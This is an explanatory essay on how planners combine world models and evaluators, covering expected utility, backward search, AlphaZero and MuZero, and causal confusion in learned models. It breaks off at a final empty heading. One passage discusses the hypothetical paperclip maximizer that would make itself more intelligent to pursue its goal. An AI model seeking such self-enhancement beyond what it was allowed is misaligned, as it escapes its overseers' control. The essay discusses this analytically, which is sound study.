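# Why planning requires predicting consequences, and how a desired end state selects the plan

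## Plans, world models and goals

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. Psychologists study how people and animals plan, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) write programs that plan, such as chess engines and robot controllers. On the usual account, a planner must be able to predict what each course of action would lead to and rank the predicted results. This matters for AI safety because the ranking determines which plan is chosen, and nothing in the procedure checks that the ranking is a good one.

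Suppose a driver sets out for the doctor's office on a road she also takes to work. If she has the appointment in mind when she reaches the junction where the routes split, she turns off because that road leads to the doctor. If a phone call has distracted her, she may well drive straight on and notice only in the company car park. She drives competently in both cases, but only in the first does she choose an action for its expected result. In the second, she responds to a familiar road out of habit, regardless of where she wanted to be that morning.

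Psychologists call the mistake a slip of action. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, explain it by a direct link between stimulus and response. Past rewards strengthen this link, which can then trigger the behaviour before the person has considered what it now leads to. To tell such a habit from a choice made for its result, experimenters make the result less desirable and watch whether the behaviour changes. *Action Slips in Food Choices* describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters put half the rats off the pellets by pairing them with a drug-induced sickness, then counted lever presses in a test that delivered no pellets, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew. The rats that had been put off the pellets pressed less than the others after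 moderate training, but there was no significant difference after extensive training.

People do the same on a small scale. Watson and colleagues had 23 volunteers learn which of two keys won them the fruit inside each of six boxes. Then a screen crossed out two of the fruits, which now lost them points, and the volunteers had 1.5 seconds to press or hold back. The median volunteer pressed by mistake on 5 of the 72 trials with a crossed-out fruit, and the worst did so on 47. Most of them kept the outcome in view most of the time, even in a hurry. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues gave half of their participants something else to hold in mind during the test, a rough laboratory equivalent of the driver's phone call. Those participants failed to hold back more often.

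Some psychologists doubt that such habits lack goals. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* reports Kruglanski and Szumowska's view that driving to work is itself a goal. Getting into the car in the morning activates that goal, which overrides the errand. This may well fit the driver, but it fits the overtrained rats less easily, since an animal that pressed to get pellets should have stopped once it associated pellets with sickness. One could answer that pressing had become the goal, but by that reasoning every behaviour has a goal, and the word no longer distinguishes some behaviours from others.

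### The terms

The vocabulary below is common to most work on planning, though researchers differ over the edges of some terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| State | How the world is at one moment, as far as it matters to the task | On the highway, a mile before the junction, low on time |
| Action | Something the system can do in a given state | Turn off, or drive on |
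| Plan | A sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that a system considers before carrying it out | Turn off, go left at the lights, park behind the clinic |
| Policy | A rule that maps situations to actions, whether or not it predicts anything when used | "At this junction, drive on" |
| World model, or forward model | Whatever lets a system predict the next state from the present state and an action | Her knowledge of where each road goes |
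| Evaluator | Whatever ranks or scores predicted outcomes | Her preference for arriving on time |
| Goal state | A state, or set of states, that counts as success | At the doctor's desk by nine |
| Utility function | A number for each outcome, which lets a system compare uncertain outcomes by their averages | How much worse ten minutes late is than five |
| Search | The process that proposes plans and keeps those the evaluator scores highest | Thinking of two routes and keeping the quicker |

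Researchers usually write the world model as a transition probability:

P(s' | s, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s', given that the present state is s and the system takes action a. If s is "at the junction", a is "turn off" and s' is "on the road to the doctor's town", the probability is slightly below 1, because road works might close the exit. The expression has no term for goals, so its value is the same whether the driver is going to see the doctor or visiting the town for another reason.

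"World model" is the most loosely used term in the table. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that produce observations and actions together, and notes that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model of the world. If every successful policy counts, the claim that capable systems have world models is true but tells us very little. The table uses a narrower sense, in which a system has a world model only if some part of it produces a prediction for a given state and action. By this definition, every planner has a world model. Some systems can act well without planning, at least in settings that don't change, by using a policy that model-free learning produces from past results alone.

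Zhu's formal definitions also allow for a system that cannot see the whole state. Its policy then has to work from the history of what it has observed and done. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) gives the example of a driver who is not looking in the mirror. She cannot see the cars in the next lane, but whether she can change lanes depends on them, so she has to keep track of them in memory.

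The same textbook uses an automated taxi to show what prediction and goals add. The simplest version follows rules that link a condition to an action, such as braking when the car in front shows its brake lights. The designer has worked out the right response beforehand, so the taxi doesn't predict what will happen. A goal-based taxi could reach the same action by predicting that the car in front will slow down and that only braking will avoid hitting it. This takes more steps, but it makes the taxi easier to adapt. When it rains, revising one fact about how well the brakes work changes every behaviour that depends on braking, whereas the designer of the rule-following taxi has to rewrite many rules. For a new destination, the goal-based taxi keeps its knowledge of the roads and needs only a new goal state, while the other taxi's rules about where to turn must all be replaced because they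 serve a single destination.

Russell and Norvig point out that even a perfect description of the present state is not enough to decide whether a taxi at a junction should turn left, turn right or go straight on, because the decision also depends on the taxi's destination. Many routes reach that destination, and some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. A goal state only divides outcomes into success and failure. A utility function can also specify how to trade speed against safety, and how to weigh an important goal that will probably fail against a minor one that will probably succeed.

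### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought works by running a model of the world. In his account, a person translates an external process into symbols, reasons from them to further symbols, and translates the result back into the world, either by building something or by recognising that a prediction has come true. An engineer can therefore find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge.

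Craik took his idea of a model from machines. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, combined oscillations of different frequencies as the tide does, and so gave the height of the water at a chosen place, although it looked nothing like the sea. For Craik, a model works in the same way as the original in the respects that matter at the time, and is worth having because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* used a model in a tank for this reason.

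The idea was not entirely new. *What are mental models?* traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as mental experiments on a diagram. Craik called his own proposal a hypothesis and described the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology as scanty. He acknowledged that the mind may not work only in this way, and warned that every model breaks down somewhere because it differs from the thing it models.

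Craik's best-known passage says that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arise. Most of the chapter is about trying out alternatives, and Craik says almost nothing about what makes one of them the best. This gap is easy to miss in his bridge example, because everyone agrees that a bridge should hold up the train. It is easier to see with the tide predictor, which calculates the height of the water, because someone still has to decide whether high water is welcome.

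Fifteen years later, in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) presented the General Problem Solver, a computer program they developed with the programmer J. C. Shaw. The program starts with separate descriptions of the present state and the desired state, and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. It compares the two states, picks a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator can't be applied yet, the program sets a smaller goal of making it applicable and works on that goal in the same way. A driver who needs to get to the doctor's office might reason similarly. The difference between the present and desired states is distance, and driving reduces distance. But the tank is empty, so the driver has to fill it first.

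This method involves prediction, though in a piecemeal form. The information that driving reduces distance describes an effect of driving, and a program with wrong information of this kind would pick useless operators. Whoever sets the problem supplies the desired state, and the program compares and reduces differences in the same way for any target described in the right format.

### "Consequentialist" in alignment writing

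In AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, writers call a system of this kind a consequentialist. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies by predicting their consequences and preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist within the game. People can link consequences across subjects. In the article's example, a chess move helps win a tournament, the prize money pays for a rented car, and the car is used to get milk from the supermarket.

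Alignment writers often argue that a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, would try to make itself more intelligent. Arbital lists what this argument assumes. The machine must be able to forecast what happens if it improves itself and what happens if it does not, and its forecasts must show more paperclips with the improvement. It must also rank outcomes by paperclips and output the action it predicts will lead to the most of them. If any of these assumptions fails, the conclusion does not follow, however intelligent the machine is in other ways.

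Arbital uses the term pseudoconsequentialist for processes that produce similar results without forecasting. Natural selection, for example, kept whatever had worked for earlier spiders, and spiders now build webs that catch prey. Birth control shows how this differs from forecasting, because human genes remain as past selection left them even though sex often no longer leads to children. The overtrained rats make the same kind of error when they press the lever for pellets that are now associated with sickness.

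Consequentialism in ethics differs from consequentialism in the alignment sense. The ethical theory holds that results are what make actions right, and it usually comes with a view about which results are good. John Stuart Mill's utilitarian version holds that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. A paperclip maximizer is a consequentialist in the alignment sense because it chooses actions by their predicted results, but it gives happiness no weight when it ranks outcomes. A convinced utilitarian can also act out of habit without considering the results, for example by driving to work on the wrong morning.

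### Two senses of "desirable"

The word "desirable" is similarly ambiguous. Russell and Norvig write that goal information describes "desirable" situations, such as being at the passenger's destination. For their purposes, the word need only mean that the program selects actions that lead there. In ordinary speech, a desirable outcome is one worth bringing about.

Philosophers have argued over the step between these meanings for more than a century. Mill reasoned that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore attacked the analogy in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He objected that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what ought to be desired, just as "detestable" means what ought to be detested. "Are not bad desires also possible?" he asked.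 Moore may be too hard on Mill, who wrote of evidence rather than meaning, but the distinction between what people desire and what they ought to desire still holds.

In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick offered a reading between the two. He took the desirable to be what a person would desire if they judged it attainable, which need not be what they ought to desire. A prudent person stops longing for perfect health once it is out of reach, but still thinks it just as good. A planner does not have to meet even this weaker standard. The fact that a program selects for an outcome does not show that anyone would want it under better conditions, let alone that it is worth wanting.

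A taxi driver uses the same map, predictions and search to take a burglar to an empty house as to take a patient to the doctor. For planning, the burglar's address counts as a desired end state because the driver chooses a route to reach it, whether or not it is a good place to go. Many alignment writers hold that the driver's intelligence is also a separate matter from whether the destination is good. The definitions require a planner to rank outcomes, but they don't require any particular ranking. What else planning needs, and whether any of it makes the ends good, are open questions.

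## How predictions and an evaluation together select a plan

The argument that a planner needs both a world model and an evaluator has four premises:

1. To choose one plan over another for a reason, a system needs a ranking of the plans.
2. A plan that nobody has tried has no past results, so its own record cannot give it a place in the ranking.
3. The system must therefore rank it by the results it predicts.
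4. Predicted results have no order of merit until an evaluator supplies one.

The first premise is close to a definition. A system could toss a coin instead of ranking the options, but then the quality of its plan would depend on luck. The ranking can be as crude as sorting plans into acceptable and unacceptable. The second premise is also true, though newness comes in degrees. The driver has never gone to the doctor on this morning in this traffic, but she learned nearly everything she needs to know from earlier trips.

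Premise 3 is the weakest, because the past results of other plans can also rank a new one. A chess player in an unfamiliar position may move a knight towards the centre simply because such moves have usually gone well. Arbital gives the example of a program that has learned Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The program may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves and may just repeat whatever won last time, which works as long as the game stays much the same. Calling this an implicit prediction that similar moves have similar results stretches the word "prediction" too far, just as counting every successful policy as a world model stretches that term.

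*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs for noughts and crosses. One looks up each move in a table. The other uses minimax, working through the possible continuations and picking the move with the best result against the opponent's best replies. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays optimally, but the table program loses to any half-competent opponent. A more defensible version of premise 3 is that a system needs prediction when a new plan differs from familiar ones in ways that matter, or when the goal has changed.

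A program that predicts what a skilled person would do, and then does it, may not need an evaluator of its own, but it still relies on the person's evaluation. The person had some reason for preferring one result to another, and copying the person's choices also copies the effects of that preference. Imitation is therefore only an apparent counterexample to premise 4. Arbital goes further and argues that an AI imitating a human planner must represent the planning somewhere inside itself. That may be too strong for simple tasks, where a record of the person's past choices would be enough, though those choices still reflect the person's ranking of results.

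### Propose, predict, evaluate, revise

In an old puzzle, a person has to cut a hole in a postcard large enough to climb through. Someone who has never seen the puzzle can't rely on habit. They might first think of cutting out the middle, picture the result, and see that the hole would be smaller than the card. The hole needs a much longer edge, so they might next think of cutting the card in a spiral. That would give a long strip, but with two loose ends and no hole. The next idea has to keep the length and join the ends. One solution is to fold the card in half, cut slits alternately from the fold and from the open edges, starting and finishing at the fold, and then cut along the fold except at its two ends. The card opens into a thin zigzag ring.

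On each attempt, the solver proposes a plan, predicts its result, evaluates that result, and revises the plan. They can do all of this before picking up the scissors. The evaluator can be very simple here, since it only has to check whether a person fits through the hole. Most of the difficulty is in thinking of the right cut and picturing what it does to the card.

Good proposals matter because there are usually far too many plans to check. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences. Past experience can help a planning system choose which ones to consider. A habit that would be unsafe as a final decision can still be a good suggestion, because the system can predict where it leads and reject it. Revision also saves work, because the reason the spiral fails rules out many other cuts.

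The loop also needs a stopping point. *Discrete Planning*, a chapter of a planning textbook, uses the term "feasible planning" for problems where the only concern is reaching a goal state. In these problems, the planner can stop at the first plan that works. If some successful plans are better than others, it has to keep searching until it finds the best one or until more thinking is no longer worth the time.

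### Choosing when the results are uncertain

The postcard puzzle has no uncertainty, since a given cut always has the same effect. Where an action could have several results, the usual rule is to choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s' | s, a) × U(s'), summed over every possible next state s'

The first factor comes from the world model and the second from the utility function. The sum is the action's expected utility, the average score it would get if the same situation came up many times. Here a can stand for a whole plan, and s' for the state where the plan ends.

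Suppose a van must take medicine across town by noon. It would arrive on time with probability 0.80 by the main road, 0.90 by the bridge, and 0.99 through a crowded park. Driving through the park also has a 0.20 chance of injuring someone, while the other two routes carry no risk of injury. An evaluator that scores only punctuality gives 1 for arriving by noon and 0 for arriving late, so a plan's expected score is its probability of arriving on time. A second evaluator also subtracts 10 for an injury.

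| Plan | Chance of arriving by noon | Chance of an injury | Score for punctuality alone | Score with 10 off for an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Park | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01 |

The first evaluator picks the park, and the second picks the bridge. Both use the same predictions, and the planner is equally competent in both cases.

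The size of the penalty also matters. Arbital notes that uncertain forecasts call for a utility function because an order of preference is not enough, and small penalties show why. With a penalty of 0.3 for an injury, the park scores 0.93 and wins. With a penalty of 0.6, it scores 0.87 and loses to the bridge. Both evaluations put the possible outcomes in the same order: on time with nobody hurt, on time with an injury, late with nobody hurt, late with an injury. They differ only in how much worse an injury makes an outcome, and the choice switches from the park to the bridge when the penalty rises above 0.45.

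A very cautious planner might deal with uncertainty by comparing the plans' worst possible results instead of averaging. The main road and the bridge would then tie, since either might make the van late, and the park would come last. This planner also needs predictions and an evaluator, so the four premises do not depend on the expected-utility rule.

A good evaluator can still pick a bad plan if the world model's predictions are wrong or incomplete. Suppose the bridge closed this morning and the world model does not include the closure. The evaluator that subtracts 10 for injuries still gives the bridge 0.90 and picks it, so the medicine does not arrive by noon. The main road would have been the better choice. Now suppose the bridge is open, but the model does not predict injuries. The planner then uses 0 as the chance of an injury in the park, so the penalty is 0 and the same evaluator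 picks the park with a score of 0.99.

Someone who saw the van drive through the park could not tell from that one trip whether the evaluator gave injuries no weight or the model failed to predict them. A larger penalty for injuries has no effect if the model never predicts any, and if the evaluator ignores injuries, predicting them better won't help either. One way to tell which fault is present is to correct the model and see whether the route changes.

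The rule is also limited to the plans proposed to it. A pharmacy on the far side of town may stock the same medicine, and a phone call would then be better than all three routes. If nothing in the system proposes the call, the system won't choose it, even with a perfect model and a perfect evaluator.

### Searching forward and backward

Forward search starts from the present state and applies each available action, then each action available in the resulting states, until it reaches the goal. Backward search, or backward chaining, starts from the goal and works out which states and actions could lead there. LaValle (2020) describes it as forward search on a map with every arrow reversed, so every forward method has a backward counterpart. Working backward can be quicker when there are many ways to leave the present state. For a five-step plan, ten options at each step forward give 100,000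 possible sequences, while two options at each step backward give 32.

The textbook chapter *Planning with Certainty* gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee for Sam. The goal is that Sam no longer wants coffee. Only delivering coffee achieves this, and to deliver it the robot must be in the office and have coffee. These two conditions become the new subgoal. Picking up coffee cannot be the step just before delivery, because it would leave the robot at the coffee shop. The previous step must therefore be a move into the office, and the robot must already have the coffee when it sets off. The planner keeps working backward until it reaches conditions that are already true, and the robot then carries out the steps in reverse order.

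Backward chaining still requires predicting what delivering coffee does, but the desired end state guides the search more directly. The planner considers only actions that achieve some part of the current subgoal, and it rejects any that would undo another part. If the goal is for Sam to be satisfied and the robot to have coffee, the last action must be picking up coffee, because a delivery leaves the robot without any. If the goal does not mention the robot's coffee, delivery can be the last action even though it leaves the robot without coffee. Similarly, a backward planner whose goal is "medicine across town by noon" has no reason to reject the park, because injuring someone does not undo any part of that goal.

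The method can also produce impossible subgoals, such as an object being in two places at once. According to the chapter, the definitions of the actions often don't make this impossibility obvious. A person sees it immediately, but a planner may need to be given the fact that nothing can be in two places at once, or it will waste time looking for ways to reach the subgoal.

Some problems need no search. Suppose someone wants 40 litres of bathwater at 35 °C from a hot tap that runs at 60 °C and a cold tap that runs at 10 °C. If h and c are the litres from each tap, then h + c = 40 and 60h + 10c = 40 × 35. The only solution is 20 litres from each. The world model here is a pair of equations, and a planner can solve them for the action that produces the desired result, without testing different mixtures. Engineers call such a model invertible. The desired end state still selects the plan, and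 a planner could solve the same equations just as easily for a bath at 60 °C, which would scald the bather.

In most problems, there is no single action to solve for, because many actions may lead to the same result, or the result may depend on chance or on an opponent. A planner then has to search, and the practical difficulty is to avoid wasting time on bad plans.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

A well-known solution in AI is to learn which plans are worth considering. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value for the position. The probabilities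 serve as proposals for which moves to consider, and the value estimates how the game will end, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied, to get the board that a move leads to, because the network does not output it.

The value is already an expected utility. An estimate of 0.2 might mean a 0.6 chance of winning and a 0.4 chance of losing, or a 0.2 chance of winning and otherwise a draw. The researchers set the utilities by choosing how to score each result. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, maximised the probability of winning, which was enough for Go because the researchers treated every game as a win or a loss. In chess, maximising the probability of winning can conflict with maximising expected utility. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw and another gives a 0.4 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of losing.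 A program that maximises its chance of winning takes the gamble. On AlphaZero's scale, the draw is better because it is worth 0 and the gamble is worth −0.2.

To combine the network's outputs with the rules, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the present position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network then gives that position a value and a probability for each of its moves. The program adds the position to the tree and uses its value to update the average for every move along the path. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, searches in much the same way, and Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for choosing which move to follow. Without a small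 correction term, it is to take the move with the highest

Q + 1.25 × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, p is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the sum of n over all moves from that position. The table gives invented numbers for a position with three legal moves after 100 simulations, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

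| Move | Times tried (n) | Average value (Q) | Network's probability (p) | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| B | 19 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The next simulation follows move B. Move A has the better average, but the search has already examined it thoroughly, and the network assigns B a high enough probability to justify another simulation. If B keeps giving poor values, the search will return to A. When the simulations are over, the program chooses its actual move by how often the search tried each one, and most tries go to moves with good averages.

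The program also learns from its searches. After a game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the network's predicted value v and the actual result z. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach π, the proportions in which the search tried the moves. The last term penalizes large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ. The search usually improves on the network's first guesses. Training teaches the network to propose the moves the search would have chosen, so the next search starts from better proposals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about MuZero, where search improves the training targets and training improves later searches.

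AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 champion program, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The gap indicates how selective AlphaZero's search had become, but it doesn't mean that AlphaZero used less computing power, because the two ran on different hardware. What the network learned was specific to each type of game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

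AlphaZero depends on having the correct rules, and few situations outside board games come with them. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) deals with a version of the closed bridge, in which the environment changes after training. MuZero goes further and learns its own model. It has three learned functions:

- The representation function turns what the program has observed so far, such as recent screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
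- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives the next hidden state and the immediate reward, such as points scored.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

During the search, MuZero uses the dynamics function where AlphaZero used the rules. It evaluates a line of play by adding the predicted rewards along the way to the value of the state where the line ends. In video games, it also multiplies rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward a thousand steps away counts for about a twentieth as much as an immediate one. The researchers chose this discount, which is part of the evaluation.

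MuZero's hidden states need not match anything on the board or screen. Training only requires them to give the right rewards, values and action probabilities. This saves a great deal of work because the model can leave out details that don't affect the score. But if researchers trained a delivery system this way for punctuality alone, training would do little to make its model represent the people in the park unless they slowed the van down. Adding a penalty for injuries afterwards might have no effect until the model had learned to predict injuries.

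AlphaZero and MuZero also mix prediction with evaluation more than the premises suggest. Suppose someone reversed the rules of chess after training, so that giving checkmate lost the game. AlphaZero's learned values would be badly wrong, but its search takes the result of a finished game from the rules, so it could still avoid a checkmate only a few moves away. MuZero uses its own learned value even for finished games, so it would presumably keep playing for checkmate until someone retrained it. The minimax program for noughts and crosses adapted to this kind of change immediately because it had no learned values to correct.

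MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games without being given their rules. It also beat the best earlier program, which was model-free, in 42 of 57 Atari video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied how much MuZero searched, and the results bear on premise 3. In Go, its play kept improving with more search, even when it searched for about a hundred times longer than in training. In the Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. The program still played well with a single simulation, when it simply followed the network's proposals. The researchers suggest that by the end of training, those proposals already reflected the benefits of searching.

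Prediction had still helped to produce that network. When the researchers trained a similar network on the game Ms. Pacman with a model-free method and no search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. They think the search gave a clearer signal to learn from, though they tested this on only one game. Training does not always need a deep search, however. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes a method that trains without tree search. It predicts only one move ahead, updates the value of each position from the positions that could follow, and relies on the learned values to account for the rest of the game.

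## What a world model must get right for planning

AlphaZero used the rules of the game as its world model, and MuZero learned one from games it played itself. But many systems have to learn their model from records of what happened while someone else was acting. A model learned this way can forecast well and still lead a planner to choose bad actions.

Suppose air pressure is low on half of all days, a barometer shows the pressure correctly nine days in ten, and storms follow 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. A weather diary will show storms after 73% of low readings and 17% of high ones, and a system that learns these figures will make good forecasts. Suppose the system can also move the needle, and its goal is a dry picnic. If it assumes that the readings cause the weather, it will push the needle up and expect a 17% chance of a storm. The chance is still 45%, the average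 over all days, because moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the barometer to illustrate a common cause. Air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the reading and the storm are correlated although neither affects the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(storm | high) for the probability of a storm after seeing a high reading, and P(storm | do(high)) for the probability after setting the reading to high. In this example, the first is 0.17 and the second is 0.45. Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013, first presented in 1994) points out that standard probability theory has rules for learning from an observation but none for predicting the effect of an action.

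When a planner uses the transition probability P(s' | s, a), a has to mean do(a), that is, that the system itself takes the action, whatever led other people to take it in the past. The difference between taking an action and observing it doesn't matter if the state s already includes the common cause of the action and the outcome. For example, someone who knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the weather from a barometer's needle, whether the pressure moved it or a person did. The risk of error is greatest when a system learns from people who knew something it cannot observe.

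*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the records, opening either box always leads to a prize. A system that learns from these records and then has to choose without the expert's knowledge will pick a box at random and predict a prize with certainty, though its real chance is one half. The paper calls this a self-delusion, because the system treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is.

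Learning to drive from recordings carries a similar risk. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that observes the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes for hazards, but the system may learn to brake when the light is already on. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that, for this reason, giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. They corrected the mistake by letting the system act in the environment or query the expert.

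*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop cannot work this out from sales records alone, however many it has, because past price rises may have happened under different circumstances. It needs an experiment, or some knowledge of what causes what.

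With that knowledge, observation may be enough. If the diary also records air pressure, and pressure is the only common cause, the system can look up how often storms follow a high reading at each pressure, and weight the answers by how common each pressure is:

P(storm | do(high)) = 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.45

This is possible because the barometer was sometimes wrong, and those days show what happens when the reading is high but the pressure is low. The arithmetic is easy, but we cannot prove from the diary that pressure is the only common cause.

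Experiments can also mislead. If an experimenter looks at the sky before setting a barometer's needle, the readings will still correlate with the weather. A pill with no active ingredient may help patients because they expect it to. A planner could then correctly predict that handing out the pill works, but wrongly predict that hiding it in the patients' food would work as well. The experiment has to change one thing and leave everything else that could affect the result unchanged.

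### Mistaking luck for control

Ortega and colleagues note that the same delusion can arise when a system conditions on reaching a goal, which means it assumes success and infers what action would have come before it. Decision Transformers, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, choose their actions this way. A neural network trains on recorded runs of states, actions and the total reward still to come, and learns to predict the next action from everything before it, including that total. An operator then enters a high total, and the system takes the action the network predicts. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the network estimates only which action would probably come next in a successful run, not how good an action is.

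This works well when the same action always has the same effect. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how it fails when luck is involved. In their game, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, which means it loses 6 the other half of the time. A third is also a losing gamble on average and never pays exactly 1. Suppose the records contain 100 runs of each action. Then 150 runs paid 1, and 50 of those came from the gamble. A system that an operator asks for a reward of 1 will imitate these 150 runs and gamble a third of the time. Its average reward is

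2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. The runs in which the gamble lost 6 have no influence, because they did not end in the reward the operator asked for. With a million runs, the proportions would be the same.

The system chooses actions using P(action | success), while a planner needs P(success | do(action)). These probabilities can rank actions differently even without hidden causes. By Bayes' rule, P(action | success) is proportional to P(success | action) × P(action), so an action scores higher simply because people took it more often.

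Paster and colleagues prove that a system of this kind reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A reward of 1 fails this test because it reveals that any gamble in the run succeeded. Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs so that a run's group does not reveal whether the run was lucky, then labels each run with its group's average reward. In the gambling game, the groups could be the three actions, and only the safe action's group would average 1. They compared ESPER with ordinary conditioning on reward and with CQL, a method that learns the value of each action. The best possible score in every task is 1.

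| Task | Conditioning on reward | ESPER | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly conditions only on what the system can control, and also reports better results where chance plays a large part. The method still cannot join the good half of one recorded run to the good half of another, as methods that learn values can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that conditioning on reward finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the records cover expert behaviour, and each level of reward points to a single best action.

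Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defends the method for a more modest aim. He proves that exactly imitating the successful runs never gives a lower success rate than the original runs had, though it may barely improve on it. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the records contain equal numbers of each, the imitator's success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. The gambling game is consistent with this result. Both gambles lose on average, so the recorded runs averaged less than −0.5. The imitator's −0.17 is an improvement, but still far worse than 1.

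Russo's guarantee requires "success" to mean what the operator wants, but operators often define it as a reward above some threshold. In Russo's example, 99 options have an average reward of 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or close to 1, while one option reliably gives about 0.9. A moderately high threshold selects the reliable option and works better than the exact method. A threshold close to 1 favours the volatile options, because the reliable one rarely gets that high. The system may then copy lucky runs and perform worse than the original runs.

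### Errors over many steps

A model that gets causes right can still have a small chance of error at each step. If each prediction is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all are correct is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 for ten predictions and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for a hundred. A driver who is right about 99% of junctions would probably misjudge at least one on a route with a hundred.

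Independence is a convenient assumption, and it can be too kind or too harsh. One mistake may put the imagined driver on a road the model knows nothing about, where further mistakes are more likely. On the other hand, a wrong prediction about the colour of the next car makes no difference to the route. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give a worst-case limit that does not need independence. For a plan with H steps, the model's estimate of the total reward is wrong by at most

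H × e + ½ × H × (H − 1) × R × d

Here e is the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step, R is the largest possible reward for a step, and d is the largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. Suppose the predicted rewards are exactly right, R is 1 and d is 0.01. With ten steps, the estimated total reward can be wrong by up to 0.45 out of a possible 10. With a hundred, it can be wrong by up to 49.5 out of 100. The limit grows with the square of the number of steps because an early error can affect every later reward.

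The usual remedy for prediction errors is to replan. The system makes a long plan, takes only the first step, observes where it is, and plans again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control. Because the system replans after every step, its predictions need to be good enough to choose the next step, rather than to carry out the whole plan.

Replanning updates the system's estimate of its current state, but it doesn't correct the model. If a driver's map wrongly shows a bridge as open, her route will lead back to it after every detour until she updates the map. Replanning also can't undo some first steps, such as selling the car before finding out that there is no bus.

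### What the model may leave out

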